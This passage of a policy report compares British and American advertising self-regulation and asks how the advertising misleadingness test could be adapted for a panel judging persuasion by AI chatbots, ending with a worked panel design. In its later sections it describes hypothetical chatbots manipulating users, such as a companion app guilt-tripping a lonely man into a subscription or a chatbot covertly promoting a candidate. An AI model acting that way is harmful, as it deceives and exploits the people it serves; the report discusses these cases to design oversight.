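| Referral | Trading Standards or the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA); Ofcom for broadcasters | The FTC, other federal agencies and state attorneys general |

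Suppose the Council upholds the complaint about Dorran's heater poster and Dorran refuses to take it down. CAP can ask the company that owns the bus shelters to stop displaying it. That company belongs to the industry that funds the ASA and would probably agree, which would end Dorran's campaign without a court order. This works much less well against a claim on Dorran's own website, because Dorran doesn't need a media owner to publish it. The ASA then relies on bad publicity, on platforms removing ads that lead to the page and, as a last resort, on the law.

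The ASA has stronger legal backing on television and radio, where it works under contract from Ofcom. The ASA's *About regulation* calls this arrangement co-regulation. A broadcaster that kept showing a banned ad would risk a fine or, in the worst case, losing its licence. For other ads, the CMA has had the power since April 2025 to decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

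A referral doesn't guarantee any of this, because the public authority has its own priorities and has to investigate the case under the law instead of enforcing the ASA's ruling. Referral may be useful mainly as a threat. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued in the 1990s that regulators can settle most cases by persuasion if companies believe that harsher penalties will follow when persuasion fails. On that view, an advertiser's response to a mild request depends partly on how likely it thinks a referral is and what it expects the authority to do with one.

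### What followed from referrals to the FTC

BBB National Programs marks 12 of the cases NAD closed in 2025 with a code that appears to mean "referred to government". Eight were new disputes and four were compliance checks. The 12 included a Pfizer challenge to a rival drug company and two cases about replacement filters for air purifiers.

The summary table doesn't record what the authorities did after a referral, so it can't show whether referral changes an advertiser's behaviour. The arrangement has at least some official support. *Inside NAD 2025* (2025), the law firm Davis+Gilbert's account of NAD's September 2025 conference, reports that Christopher Mufarrige, the FTC's director of consumer protection, said the agency would keep taking NAD's referrals. Agreeing to take referrals doesn't commit the agency to acting on them.

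Even a decision to refer a company to the FTC may not be final. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Finds T-Mobile Failed to Comply with Panel Recommendations* reports that T-Mobile had made no "bona fide attempt" to follow a NARB decision despite having ample time, so NARB decided to refer it to the FTC. T-Mobile then said it would ask NAD to reopen the case and consider new evidence, which seems to have put the referral on hold.

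### The platform principles

The ASA uses the Intermediary and Platform Principles to address the gap in its online powers. Under these principles, social media companies and the firms whose software buys and sells online ad space commit to helping the ASA apply its rules. The ASA began testing the principles in 2022 with companies including Google, Meta and TikTok. The companies agreed, among other things, to tell advertisers about the CAP Code and to act on ads the ASA reported to them when the advertiser would not co-operate.

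Under the principles, a platform has much the same role as the owner of a bus shelter that carries ads. It removes an ad after the ASA has judged it misleading, but doesn't make that judgment itself. It can remove the ad even if the advertiser is abroad or ignores letters.

The principles remain voluntary. In its 2025 annual report, the ASA said it had brought more social media and ad-buying platforms into the work and expected to formalise the framework in 2026. *ASA & CAP 2025 Annual Report* (2026), a June note from the law firm RPC, points out that the ASA had not yet set out the final obligations. RPC expects that platforms will have to show they have controls that work at scale, beyond removing ads after complaints, and advises them to keep audit records now.

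If the final version includes figures for each platform on how many ads the ASA reported, how many the platform removed and how long that took, outsiders could compare the platforms. Without those figures, they would have to rely on the ASA's assurances about companies that help to fund it.

### How many advertisers comply

The best British compliance figures come from the ASA's own monitoring, such as the 96% for online alcohol ads and the 57% for influencer ads. For the influencer study, the ASA captured 50,000 pieces of content from 509 Instagram and TikTok accounts, and its staff checked a sample of the ads it flagged. It found that 34% of the ads had no disclosure and another 9% used unclear labels.

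The ASA presents the 57% as a clear improvement on the 35% it recorded in 2021. It probably is, but the earlier study covered only Instagram, so the two figures aren't fully comparable. Influencers are also hard for the ASA to sanction effectively, because there are so many of them, they publish on their own accounts, and few competitors report them. In 2022, a House of Commons committee examining influencer marketing recommended giving the ASA legal powers to enforce its Code. Compliance has risen since then without those powers, though a third of the ads still had no label.

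These figures measure how many ads follow the rules, not how many advertisers obey a ruling. The weight-loss project comes closer to measuring the second, since only one of the 46 advertisers that CAP contacted failed to reply. But in every case, the ASA or CAP was measuring the results of its own work. An independent body could check a random sample of advertisers six months after a ruling and publish how many had returned to the banned claim.

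NAD's figures give only a rough idea of how often advertisers comply. Eight of the 119 new disputes it closed in 2025 ended in a referral (about 7%), but nobody reports what most of the other advertisers did next, so the share that complied is unknown. Four of the 24 compliance checks ended in a referral (17%), but companies usually ask for a check when they suspect a problem, so that rate is probably too high for advertisers in general.

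Of those 24 checks, 23 were in cases brought by competitors. Only one was in a case that began with NAD's own monitoring, although monitoring produces about a fifth of its cases. Advertisers in monitoring cases may comply more often, but it seems at least as likely that their promises get less attention because no rival is watching.

### How strong the case against self-regulation is

The critics' best evidence is T-Mobile's record, although the account comes from its rival AT&T. AT&T's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), filed in a Texas federal court, lists 16 cases since the start of 2022 in which NAD or NARB found fault with T-Mobile's advertising. AT&T says that is more than for the whole consumer electronics industry or the whole financial sector. It accuses T-Mobile of asking for extensions and delaying fixes so that misleading ads can run for months, and it says NAD rarely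 enforces its own deadlines.

The total of 16 makes AT&T's argument look slightly stronger than it is. It includes two claims that were each counted twice because two competitors challenged them, and a company with aggressive rivals will always face more challenges. The repeated objections to similar claims are better evidence. NAD objected to T-Mobile's claims about saving 20% in November 2022, November 2024, January 2025 and May 2025. It also rejected a "Price Lock" claim in 2022 and another in 2024. T-Mobile would probably have changed its claims sooner if it had feared the consequences.

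Weak sanctions help to explain this. When NAD ruled against T-Mobile again in January 2026, Android Authority's *Watchdog sides with AT&T in false advertising dispute with T-Mobile* (2026) said the decision meant "very little immediately" for the company. A misleading campaign that brings in customers for five months may still have been worth running if the only penalty is having to stop. Neither the ASA nor NAD can take away the profit or compensate the people the ad misled.

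Defenders of self-regulation reply that rivals do much of the enforcing, and AT&T's own cases support them. After NAD ruled against two of T-Mobile's savings claims in January 2025, it had checked compliance on both by October and on one of them again by December. A public agency probably wouldn't follow a phone company's slogans so closely. But the three checks in a year also show that a single decision did not settle the matter.

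The objection that the industry writes its own rules applies mainly to Britain, where CAP writes them. Part of the answer is that the Council has a lay majority and a separate committee advises CAP on proposed changes from the consumer's point of view. The rules also can't permit what the law forbids. The more serious risk is that CAP never writes rules that would be expensive for its members. Parliament can step in when that happens, as it did with ads for less healthy food. Since January 2026 the law has banned paid online ads for identifiable less healthy products, and television ads for them between 5.30am and 9pm. The ASA administers the restrictions, and CAP wrote the guidance.

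A formal ASA case is free for the complainant, and a NAD case usually costs far less than a federal lawsuit, which can take years. But speed is a limited argument for self-regulation, because a court can act quickly in an emergency. In December 2025, for example, a Texas judge granted AT&T a restraining order against T-Mobile in a separate dispute over customer data. Neither the ASA nor NAD would normally stop an ad before deciding the case, and neither could punish an advertiser for ignoring an order to stop it.

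Published reasons are a better defence. Anyone can read an ASA ruling and argue with it, whereas companies often settle lawsuits without explaining what was wrong with the ad. Some public officials also prefer the voluntary system on principle. Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, wrote that industry self-regulation is "better for everyone than government regulation". BBB National Programs quotes him in its annual report, and he gave the keynote at NAD's conference, so he is hardly neutral. Still, an agency that can't pursue every misleading phone ad has a practical reason to want someone else to handle most of them.

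On balance, the critics are right that the sanctions do little to deter a large company that is willing to lose repeatedly. Their case is weaker for ordinary advertisers, most of whom would rather change a headline than argue about it. A mild sanction is usually enough for those companies, and a stronger one would mainly lead to more involvement by lawyers.

### When AT&T advertised with NAD's decisions

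In October 2025, AT&T tested how far NAD could hold its members to their agreement. It launched a television ad in which the actor Luke Wilson calls T-Mobile "the master at breaking promises" and a mock newspaper carries the headline "T-Mobile Most Challenged for Deceptive Ads". The ad didn't name NAD, but AT&T's press release said the "advertising watchdog" had asked T-Mobile to correct its claims 16 times in four years.

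Under NAD's procedures, a company that takes part in a case thereby agrees not to use NAD's decisions for promotional purposes. Without this rule, companies would be less willing to defend their ads at NAD, because rivals could use their losses in commercials. The day after AT&T's campaign began, BBB National Programs (2025) announced that AT&T had broken the rule, and NAD demanded that it remove the material. According to AT&T, several television networks then paused the ad.

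AT&T sued BBB National Programs on 30 October. It argued that:

- the ad and press release repeated public facts and didn't use any particular decision
- AT&T had never signed a contract binding it to NAD's procedures
- a court order against truthful advertising would violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

The second argument was the most dangerous for NAD, because if taking part doesn't bind a company to the procedures, the promise of confidentiality may not bind it either. Within six weeks of AT&T's lawsuit, T-Mobile had refused to take part in a new AT&T challenge to its 5G capacity claims while the suit was pending. Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Drops Ad Watchdog Suit* (2025) reports that T-Mobile was worried about sharing information with an opponent that said NAD's rules didn't apply to it. NAD followed its procedures and referred T-Mobile to the FTC and state attorneys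 general, as BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Will Refer T-Mobile to the Federal Trade Commission* (2025) announced on 10 December.

Eight days later, BBB National Programs withdrew its demand "in all respects". According to The Desk, which obtained the letter (*BBB National Programs retracts challenge of AT&T ad spot*, 2025), the organisation now accepted that the ad relied on public information, not a specific NAD decision, and that NAD's policies didn't stop networks from showing it. AT&T dropped the lawsuit the next day, so no judge decided whether the procedures bind the companies that use them.

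A T-Mobile spokesperson called the reversal "sad for our industry" and suggested that AT&T had threatened a small non-profit with expensive litigation. T-Mobile was the target of the ad, so it was bound to dislike the outcome, but AT&T does have far more resources than NAD. AT&T's objection to the rule was also fair, because publicity is one of NAD's few sanctions and banning companies from repeating its findings in ads weakens that sanction. NAD could let companies cite a rival's record in standard wording that gives the number of cases, who brought them and how many the rival won.

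The system survived the dispute, although no public authority forced either company to keep using it. In January 2026, NAD decided another of AT&T's challenges, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain T-Mobile Claims Supported, Recommends Modifications to Others* (2026). NAD accepted T-Mobile's claim to have raised its own prices only once, but rejected the claim that AT&T and Verizon had announced ten price rises in two years. It also rejected a line about a satellite service, "If customers can see the sky, they're connected". T-Mobile appealed, but NARB also recommended dropping the satellite line, and T-Mobile promised to comply, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Recommends T-Mobile Discontinue or Modify Certain T Satellite* claims.

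By the summer, though, the phone companies were taking their advertising disputes to court. In August 2026, AT&T sued T-Mobile for false advertising. It also sued the cable company Charter, alleging that Charter's ads misled customers into thinking its network was entirely fibre (Neenan, 2026, *AT&T Sues Charter for 'Fiber-Powered Internet' Ads*). CityFibre had made much the same complaint to the ASA nine years earlier. In September, T-Mobile countersued AT&T, accusing it of "the very same tactics" (Neenan, 2026, *T-Mobile Countersuing AT&T for False Ads*). NAD can't rule on any of these claims while the lawsuits last.

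## How well the advertising test fits persuasion by AI systems

The ASA and NAD already judge many ads that involve AI, but neither judges what chatbots tell their users. A panel for those conversations could borrow the advertising test, under which a message is misleading if it would probably mislead an ordinary person in a way that could change a decision. Some of that test would work well for private conversations, but the rest depends on features of advertising that they lack.

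### AI advertising that the rules already cover

In their 2025 annual report, ASA & CAP say the British codes apply fully to "ads made with AI, ads for AI and ads placed in AI-based products".

An ad made with AI has to meet the same standard as any other. BCCR BeliefCoding advertised that 83% of its users had seen an improvement, and had apparently used AI to summarise the research behind the figure. The summary was inaccurate, according to Lewis Silkin's *AI In Advertising*, and the ASA ruled against the company.

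The ASA doesn't plan to change its codes for AI or to require a label on every ad that uses it. The ASA's chief executive, Guy Parker, said in Lewis Silkin's *From AI Sweeps To Green Claims* (2026) that an ad needs a label only if leaving it out would mislead people. An ad with a dragon doesn't need one, because viewers can tell the dragon isn't real, but an advertiser has to tell them when an influencer isn't a real person. The law firm Wiggin concludes from the ASA's ruling on a product called WiggyDog that a label doesn't excuse a false impression. If the real product doesn't look or behave like the one in the video, the ad is still misleading even if it says that AI made the video.

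Ads for AI products are now common. ASA's *AI as a Marketing Term Report* counted about 2,100 ads from 225 advertisers for products that recent advances in AI had made possible, including general assistants and companion apps. *NAD Continues To Scrutinize AI Claims* (Mon, 2026) counted four AI-related NAD inquiries in 12 months. The fourth concerned a camera that Kami Vision said could detect falls very accurately, and the company dropped its claims during the inquiry (BBB National Programs, *In National Advertising Division Inquiry, Kami Vision Voluntarily Discontinues Claims*). NAD also investigated SafelyYou on its own initiative, as it often does with health and safety claims that consumers can't easily check (Kilpatrick, *AI Claims Under the Microscope*). SafelyYou sells a similar system to care homes and advertised "over 99% accuracy". These are ordinary disputes about evidence, like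 the earlier one over the "AI-Powered" baby monitor.

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in Britain on 11 August 2026, below the answers on its free and Go plans. It matches each ad to the subject of the conversation and says that advertisers don't influence the answers. Farnham, Mason and Deamer (2026), in *Advertising in ChatGPT*, doubt whether OpenAI's label, "Sponsored", is good enough, because CAP's guidance warns companies that the word is ambiguous. They also think a clear label matters more in a chatbot, where users may assume that a machine is giving them neutral information. Parker told Lewis Silkin that he wants OpenAI in the ASA system, and Asbof intends to discuss funding with the company.

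### Where the rules stop

The CAP Code applies to ads and not to the products they advertise. The ASA's *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads* explains that, for chatbots, this means the regulator "cannot comment on the (in)actions of the AI product itself".

Suppose a woman with a large, cold living room asks a chatbot about heaters. If Dorran has paid for an ad below the answer, and the ad promises a warm room in ten minutes, the ASA can investigate. It can't investigate if the chatbot makes the same promise in its answer without anyone paying for it, even though the woman is just as likely to buy the wrong heater.

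A chatbot on Dorran's own website falls somewhere in between. The Code extends to companies' own websites, so it probably covers an automated sales assistant. But it excludes private correspondence, and Dorran could argue that a one-to-one chat qualifies. The company would have a weaker case under consumer law. At the panel Lewis Silkin reported on, Hayley Fletcher of the Competition and Markets Authority said it is largely irrelevant whether a person or an AI system generates a claim.

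Political advertising is a much larger gap, because the Code doesn't cover it and NAD doesn't handle it. A campaign could pay for a chatbot that argues with voters without coming before either body. The Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on harmful online content, wouldn't necessarily apply either. Taylor Wessing (2026) reports Ofcom's view that a standalone chatbot can fall outside the Act if it doesn't connect users with one another, search multiple sites or databases, or generate pornography.

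Advertising self-regulation protects users best when someone is selling something. Neither advertising body can rule on a chatbot that gives bad advice for free or changes someone's mind about immigration.

### What experiments show about AI persuasion

This gap matters because chatbots can be very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a human or AI persuader, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

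| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI system and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They still trailed it by 4.1 points.

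The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited its replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the explanation is the amount of information the AI provided. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people's opinions moved, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. An earlier study led by Hackenburg, published in *Science* in 2025, also linked the number of claims to persuasive effect.

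This is good evidence that false claims can persuade as well as true ones, but it doesn't show that AI persuades because its claims are false. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with changes of opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite two studies led by the psychologist Thomas Costello that support the same conclusion. Chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories in the study published in 2024, and into them in the one from 2026.

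The number of claims can't be the whole explanation either, because the coached debaters matched the slowed-down AI with fewer than half as many. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to their conversations, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of between four and five.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

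When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also could not detect any effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were paid and had agreed to a long conversation, and it may be much harder to keep people reading about social policy for 14 minutes when they are using a chatbot in ordinary life.

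### One reader and a private text

Everyone at the bus stop sees the same message on Dorran's poster, so the ASA can ask what its average reader would understand. A chatbot writes each reply for one person, using what that person has told it.

The advertising rule closest to persuasion by AI systems covers targeted and vulnerable groups, and lets the ASA judge an ad from the point of view of the group's average member. ASA & CAP recognise that bereavement, illness or money trouble can make anyone vulnerable for a time, and people often mention such things to a chatbot. But if the group is a single user, the panel is asking whether that person misunderstood, and the answer might depend on an odd belief that no system could have guessed. To keep the test objective, a panel could ask how an ordinary person who had written the same messages would have understood the reply.

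A transcript is better evidence than an ad of whether the persuader could have known that its audience was vulnerable. For a poster, the ASA has to work out whether the advertiser could have foreseen that vulnerable people would see it, whereas a transcript shows whether the user had told the chatbot, for example, that her husband died last month.

Ads are also public, so anyone can compare an ASA ruling with the ad and dispute the ruling. Conversations with a chatbot are full of personal details. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example transcripts from their thousands of conversations, because the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work, doesn't allow researchers to share the rest. The restriction is meant to protect privacy, and also to avoid releasing transcripts labelled by how persuasive they were, which somebody could use to train a more persuasive system.

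A panel could instead publish summaries of conversations, much as NAD lets advertisers summarise their trade secrets. But readers would then have to trust the panel's description of the disputed words, and a phrase that looks harmless in a summary might have been cruel in context.

### A persuader with no product

People who see an ad usually know that a company wants their money, and they discount its claims. Chatbot users may not know what views the system is promoting, or whether anyone has instructed it to persuade them. The closest rule in the Code requires ads to be obviously identifiable as ads, and a panel could easily extend it to any paid or instructed persuasion. Labeling the system as AI would not be enough, because users still wouldn't know its purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues note that such labels did not make messages less persuasive in earlier research.

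The rule would be much harder to apply if nobody had given an instruction. Advertisers are responsible for their ads even if AI wrote them, but a chatbot's slant on a policy may come from its training, the company that built an app on it, or the way the user asked the question. A panel could hold the company that offers the chatbot responsible, as a rough equivalent of the advertiser. Even if that company did not know what caused the slant, the panel could still rule on its likely effect, as the ASA does with ads.

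Requiring an advertiser to hold proof before it makes a claim is reasonable for a poster with one claim on it. A chatbot composes its claims on the spot, so nobody can collect the evidence in advance. The panel could still require the company to prove any claim that someone disputes, but mistakes would be common in long conversations even if the system were very accurate. If 2% of claims were wrong, and the errors were independent of one another, 53% of conversations with 37 claims would contain at least one error. So would 22% of conversations with 12 claims and about 6% of those with three claims, which is roughly the number a debater made before coaching. At that error rate, treating every error as a breach would put most long, informative conversations in breach.

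Advertising panels ask whether an error could affect a transactional decision. Mondaq's *What information must appear in social media ads* explains that even a click on an ad can count. But there has to be a trader and a product, so changing your mind about a housing policy doesn't count. A panel on AI persuasion would need a wider idea of a decision, covering votes, medical choices and perhaps breaking off a friendship. The wider that idea gets, the harder it is to identify the decision that the conversation might have changed. Timing also matters because the effects of persuasion fade. A shift of a few points in opinion could matter a great deal the day before an election and hardly at all a year before one.

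The advertising test's weakest assumption is probably that someone will notice and complain. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. People felt they had learned as much from the false claims as from the true ones. Among those who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, and people who now agree with the chatbot have little reason to report it.

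The ASA can search for unreported ads because ads are public or in archives that platforms let it use. Searching private conversations with chatbots would require consent from users or co-operation from the companies, and probably both. More encouragingly, Parker said that consumers increasingly use AI to draft their complaints to the ASA, and that this may be making the complaints more focused and accurate, according to Lewis Silkin. A user could perhaps ask a second chatbot to check what the first one told her, but only if she already had some doubt about it.

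### Whether outsiders can recognise manipulation

An outsider reading a transcript has some advantages over the person who took part, because he is under no pressure and can reread each claim and look things up. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to pick out factual claims and check them through web searches. A panel could use a similar system to do much of the fact-checking before its members read the transcript.

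Manipulation is harder to verify than a factual claim. Someone reading a transcript can see that a chatbot praised the user five times, but not whether the praise was sincere encouragement or a way to make her less wary. The reader also can't tell from one transcript whether the conversation changed her mind, since she might have changed it anyway. The experiments could measure persuasion only because they had control groups.

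A panel needs to know how often independent readers agree that a conversation was manipulative, and how often they are right. Measuring how often they are right requires transcripts already known to be manipulative or not. Researchers could instruct a chatbot to exploit people's insecurities in half of a set of conversations, then ask readers who didn't know about the instruction which conversations were manipulative. If readers agreed with one another but couldn't identify the right conversations, they would share a mistaken idea of what manipulation looks like. The test would be imperfect, because a chatbot may disobey the instruction or exploit people without being told to.

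The closest evidence concerns a different vague standard, what the law counts as "reasonable". In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions to 500 people and 26 language models. One question was how many minutes a typical police traffic stop should take. About half of the people gave the figure they thought reasonable, and the rest gave the figure they thought ideal. Each model answered every question 20 times.

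The models' answers generally fell within the range of people's answers, but their distribution differed significantly on 23 of the 25 questions. The models' answers were also much more uniform. For example, people disagreed about how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home, while nearly all the models' answers were 24 hours.

Patel and colleagues conclude from some of the differences that the models lean towards governments and perhaps towards companies. People's median answer for how long the government can reasonably detain an immigrant before removal was 10 days, and the models' was 90. For the share of profits a car manufacturer should spend on extra safety features, people's answer was 15% and the models' was 5%. The models' answer for how long employers can stop former staff from working for competitors was 12 months, twice as long as people's. But the models' answer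 for how much a city should charge for a permit to demonstrate was lower than people's, which doesn't fit the pattern.

Overall, the models' answers were closest to those of white male respondents aged 45 or older who had a degree. The differences were small but consistent across model families.

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, is more hopeful about using models in this way. He repeated three published studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts, using models to simulate nearly 10,000 decisions. As with the human subjects, the models' judgments of negligence depended more on what people normally do than on costs and benefits, the reverse of what legal textbooks teach. Arbel suggests that a model could serve as something like a dictionary of reasonableness judgments, if courts kept it within proper limits.

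Neither study involved reading a persuasive conversation, so both are indirect evidence. Patel and colleagues also asked the models for numbers without explanations, whereas a transcript would give a model far more to go on. But their results suggest two precautions. A panel shouldn't treat ten models as ten independent opinions, because models that nearly always agree add little to one another, and their agreement could easily be mistaken for accuracy. It should also be wary of using a model in place of human readers if that model leans even slightly towards companies and the company being judged sells AI. Models may do better at finding the obvious cases. RPC's *ASA publishes results of 'cutting-edge' trial using AI to monitor alcohol ads* notes that the model in that trial easily spotted clear breaches and was less accurate on borderline ads.

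Human readers' standard of what is reasonable could loosen as the industry gets worse. Patel and colleagues describe earlier research by Kevin Tobia, who found that people's idea of a reasonable amount of something usually falls between what they think is average and what they think is ideal. If most chatbots flatter their users, readers may come to find more flattery reasonable.

### Misleadingness alone, or pressure as well

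A panel could judge AI persuasion solely by whether it misleads. Advertising bodies have decades of experience with that test, and it gives both sides a specific claim to argue about. If a chatbot claims that a vaccine trial killed 40 people, the company can either produce the trial report or fail to. Two panels reading the same report would probably reach the same answer. The experiments also give this approach some support, since much of the AI's lead seemed to come from the information it supplied. Slowing the AI down lowered people's ratings of its arguments by about 12 points out of 100, and their feeling that it understood them by about seven.

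A chatbot can also mislead without saying anything false. If it is presented as a neutral adviser but is following an instruction to promote one candidate, it misleads people about its purpose. A one-sided answer can mislead by omission if the user asked for a fair summary. These cases resemble hidden advertising and half-true environmental claims closely enough for a panel to reason from past ASA rulings.

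But a panel that stopped there would have to clear some of the worst conduct. A companion app might tell a lonely man it will be heartbroken if he logs off, then ask for a subscription. The panel could call the heartbreak a false claim, but that would be a strange way to describe what is wrong with the message. If the app instead reminded him, truthfully, that nobody else had called him all week, the panel would have no false claim to find. The ASA banned an ad for Candy AI, an app for creating AI companions, because it promised a girlfriend who "never ignores and always wants your attention". It ruled on grounds of harm and offence, finding that the ad objectified women, and the ruling has no bearing on how the app treats its users.

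Advertising rules cover more than misleading ads. British consumer law bans aggressive marketing such as harassment, and the ASA has upheld complaints about ads that exploited people's insecurities about their bodies. Regulators therefore already rule on pressure, though it is easier to judge whether a photograph exploits an insecurity than whether 30 messages from an AI system do.

The donation experiment gives some reason to think pressure would matter in practice. Although the researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, people rated it well above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques they were asked about, including emotional appeals and getting someone to commit step by step. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. A single ten-minute chat with a stranger also can't show what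 months of flattery from a trusted companion would do.

The best objection to a rule against pressure is that pressure is sometimes right. A chatbot that keeps urging a man with chest pains to call an ambulance is pressing him hard and exploiting his fear. A panel would have to decide when the user's interests justified the pressure, and its members would bring their politics and temperaments to that decision. Companies wouldn't know in advance what pressure was allowed, so they might make their systems soften the advice that people most need to hear.

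On balance, a panel should start with misleadingness, including misleading people about the chatbot's purpose, because those rulings would be easiest to check. It should add a short list of acts that a reader can point to in a transcript, such as inventing a deadline, threatening to withdraw affection, or asking for money again after a clear refusal. The Code already bans false deadlines outright. The panel should not make general findings of flattery or exploitation until someone has shown that independent readers can agree on them.

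## A worked design for a panel on AI persuasion

Several organisations already review technology companies' decisions or test their AI systems, but none of those compared here rules on whether a chatbot treated a particular user fairly. The panel below is therefore an illustration, and its numbers are assumptions unless a source is named.

### Existing panels and pilots

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes the nearest thing to a high-volume panel. People in the EU can ask the centre to review a social media platform's decision about a post or an account, and the centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. The Oversight Board (2026), which Meta created, has 20 members and reviews decisions about content on Meta's platforms. *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (Tennison, 2026) describes a pilot panel that advises the British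 government on its own AI projects.

American states have started to recognise independent verification organisations, expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys the new laws, including a Connecticut pilot with up to five such bodies.

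| Body | What it judges | How it gets its work | Force of its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals Centre Europe | Whether a platform followed its own rules | Disputes from users and organisations | Not binding, but platforms must engage in good faith |
| Oversight Board | Posts on Meta's platforms, and Meta's policies | Appeals from users | Binding on the post; Meta must respond to policy recommendations |
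| Connecticut's pilot | AI systems, against risk standards set by the state | Companies volunteer | A verified company can use the result as evidence in civil cases |
| UK government panel | Public-sector AI projects | Works with project teams | Advice only |

Three of the other seven American laws and bills in their survey, including both federal proposals, focus on catastrophic risks. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits of catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues also describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that frightened a widow into a bad investment would fall far below that threshold.

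The Oversight Board has taken a small step toward reviewing AI persuasion. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reports that the board tested ten models with requests for political criticism and found them more likely to discourage protest against governments that restrict speech. But the board has no formal power over the companies whose models it tested, so they can ignore the results.

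### What the panel judges and where cases come from

The panel rules on one whole conversation at a time, and staff estimate how often the same thing happens in others. A single reply would be quicker to read, but a request for money can look harmless to someone who hasn't seen the two refusals before it. Patterns across many users matter most to the public, but panel members can't read 2,000 conversations.

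Each ruling names the app and the version of the chatbot it covers. Kalkar and colleagues recommend limiting findings like this because an update or a different setting can change how a system behaves. They also cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading labs. If the panel took 115 working days over a case, as the ASA may, the company would often have replaced the chatbot before the ruling, so the panel aims to rule within 30 working days.

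Cases could come from complaints, competitors, auditors or random samples. Complaints can reveal unexpected problems, but users who still believe the chatbot don't complain. Competitors choose cases that suit them. Auditors can pose as vulnerable users to look for rare harms. Only random samples show how common a breach is. Of the panel's ten new cases a month, five come from random samples, three from complaints, and two from auditors or competitors.

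The panel publishes separate results for each group. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it saw the content, but that figure covers only decisions that people chose to dispute.

A company might pay a complainant to drop a case, so the panel can open its own case about claims that the two sides have agreed to stop disputing. NAD has the same power under BBB National Programs' procedures.

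The panel's staff, not the company, must choose the sample. At the end of each month, the company gives them a numbered list of conversations without the contents, and they pick numbers at random. Software removes names and addresses before anyone reads the text. Users can opt out, but those who do may have had the most sensitive conversations, so the panel publishes the opt-out rate.

### The standard and the company's evidence

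Appeals Centre Europe judges platforms by their own rules, with reference to human rights. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), who are members of the board, want a standard that a company can't change for its own convenience, and they point to international human rights law. A company's own rules are a poor standard for this panel, because a company could avoid breaking them by promising nothing. Human rights law is much harder to rewrite, but it doesn't specify whether a company's chatbot may say an offer ends tonight.

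The panel uses a short published code instead. The code forbids a chatbot to mislead users, including about its purpose, and bans a few pressure tactics that a reader can point to in a transcript. A false or misleading statement is a breach only if it would probably affect a decision of some importance, such as one about money, health or a vote.

Companies keep their logs for a year. When staff open a case, the company has seven working days to send:

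- the full conversation
- any hidden instructions the chatbot had
- the exact version of the chatbot
- the pages or files it consulted
- earlier tests and complaints about the same behaviour.

The company also has to prove any disputed factual claim. It is harder to decide what the panel should do if the company sends nothing. Appeals Centre Europe found for the user by default in 72% of its more than 10,200 decisions because the platform hadn't supplied the content. Those users won without learning whether the platform had been right, and many wrote to the centre in frustration.

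Kalkar and colleagues would let an evaluator report insufficient evidence. This is more honest than a default win, though a company that expected to lose might welcome it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a stricter rule: until the audit meeting takes place, work that the auditors can't assess faces the same restrictions as work that has failed.

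The panel combines the two approaches. If a company withholds its logs, the panel publishes a finding of "not assessed, evidence withheld", and the company has to switch off the disputed behaviour until it hands them over. If the evidence is missing through no fault of the company, the panel reports only that it couldn't decide.

### Who decides, and what five votes add

A panel with a lay majority decides the cases, rather than staff lawyers (as at NAD) or AI experts, because the main issue is how an ordinary person would understand the conversation. Each case has a panel of five people from a pool of 20. Three are lay members, one knows about persuasion from work such as counselling or sales, and one understands AI systems. Nobody sits if they or a close relative own shares in the company, and staff remove the company's name from the papers.

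Panel members read the conversation and both sides' arguments, then vote privately without seeing a draft ruling. They then read one another's reasons and vote again. The panel publishes both vote counts, and staff write the ruling from the members' reasons.

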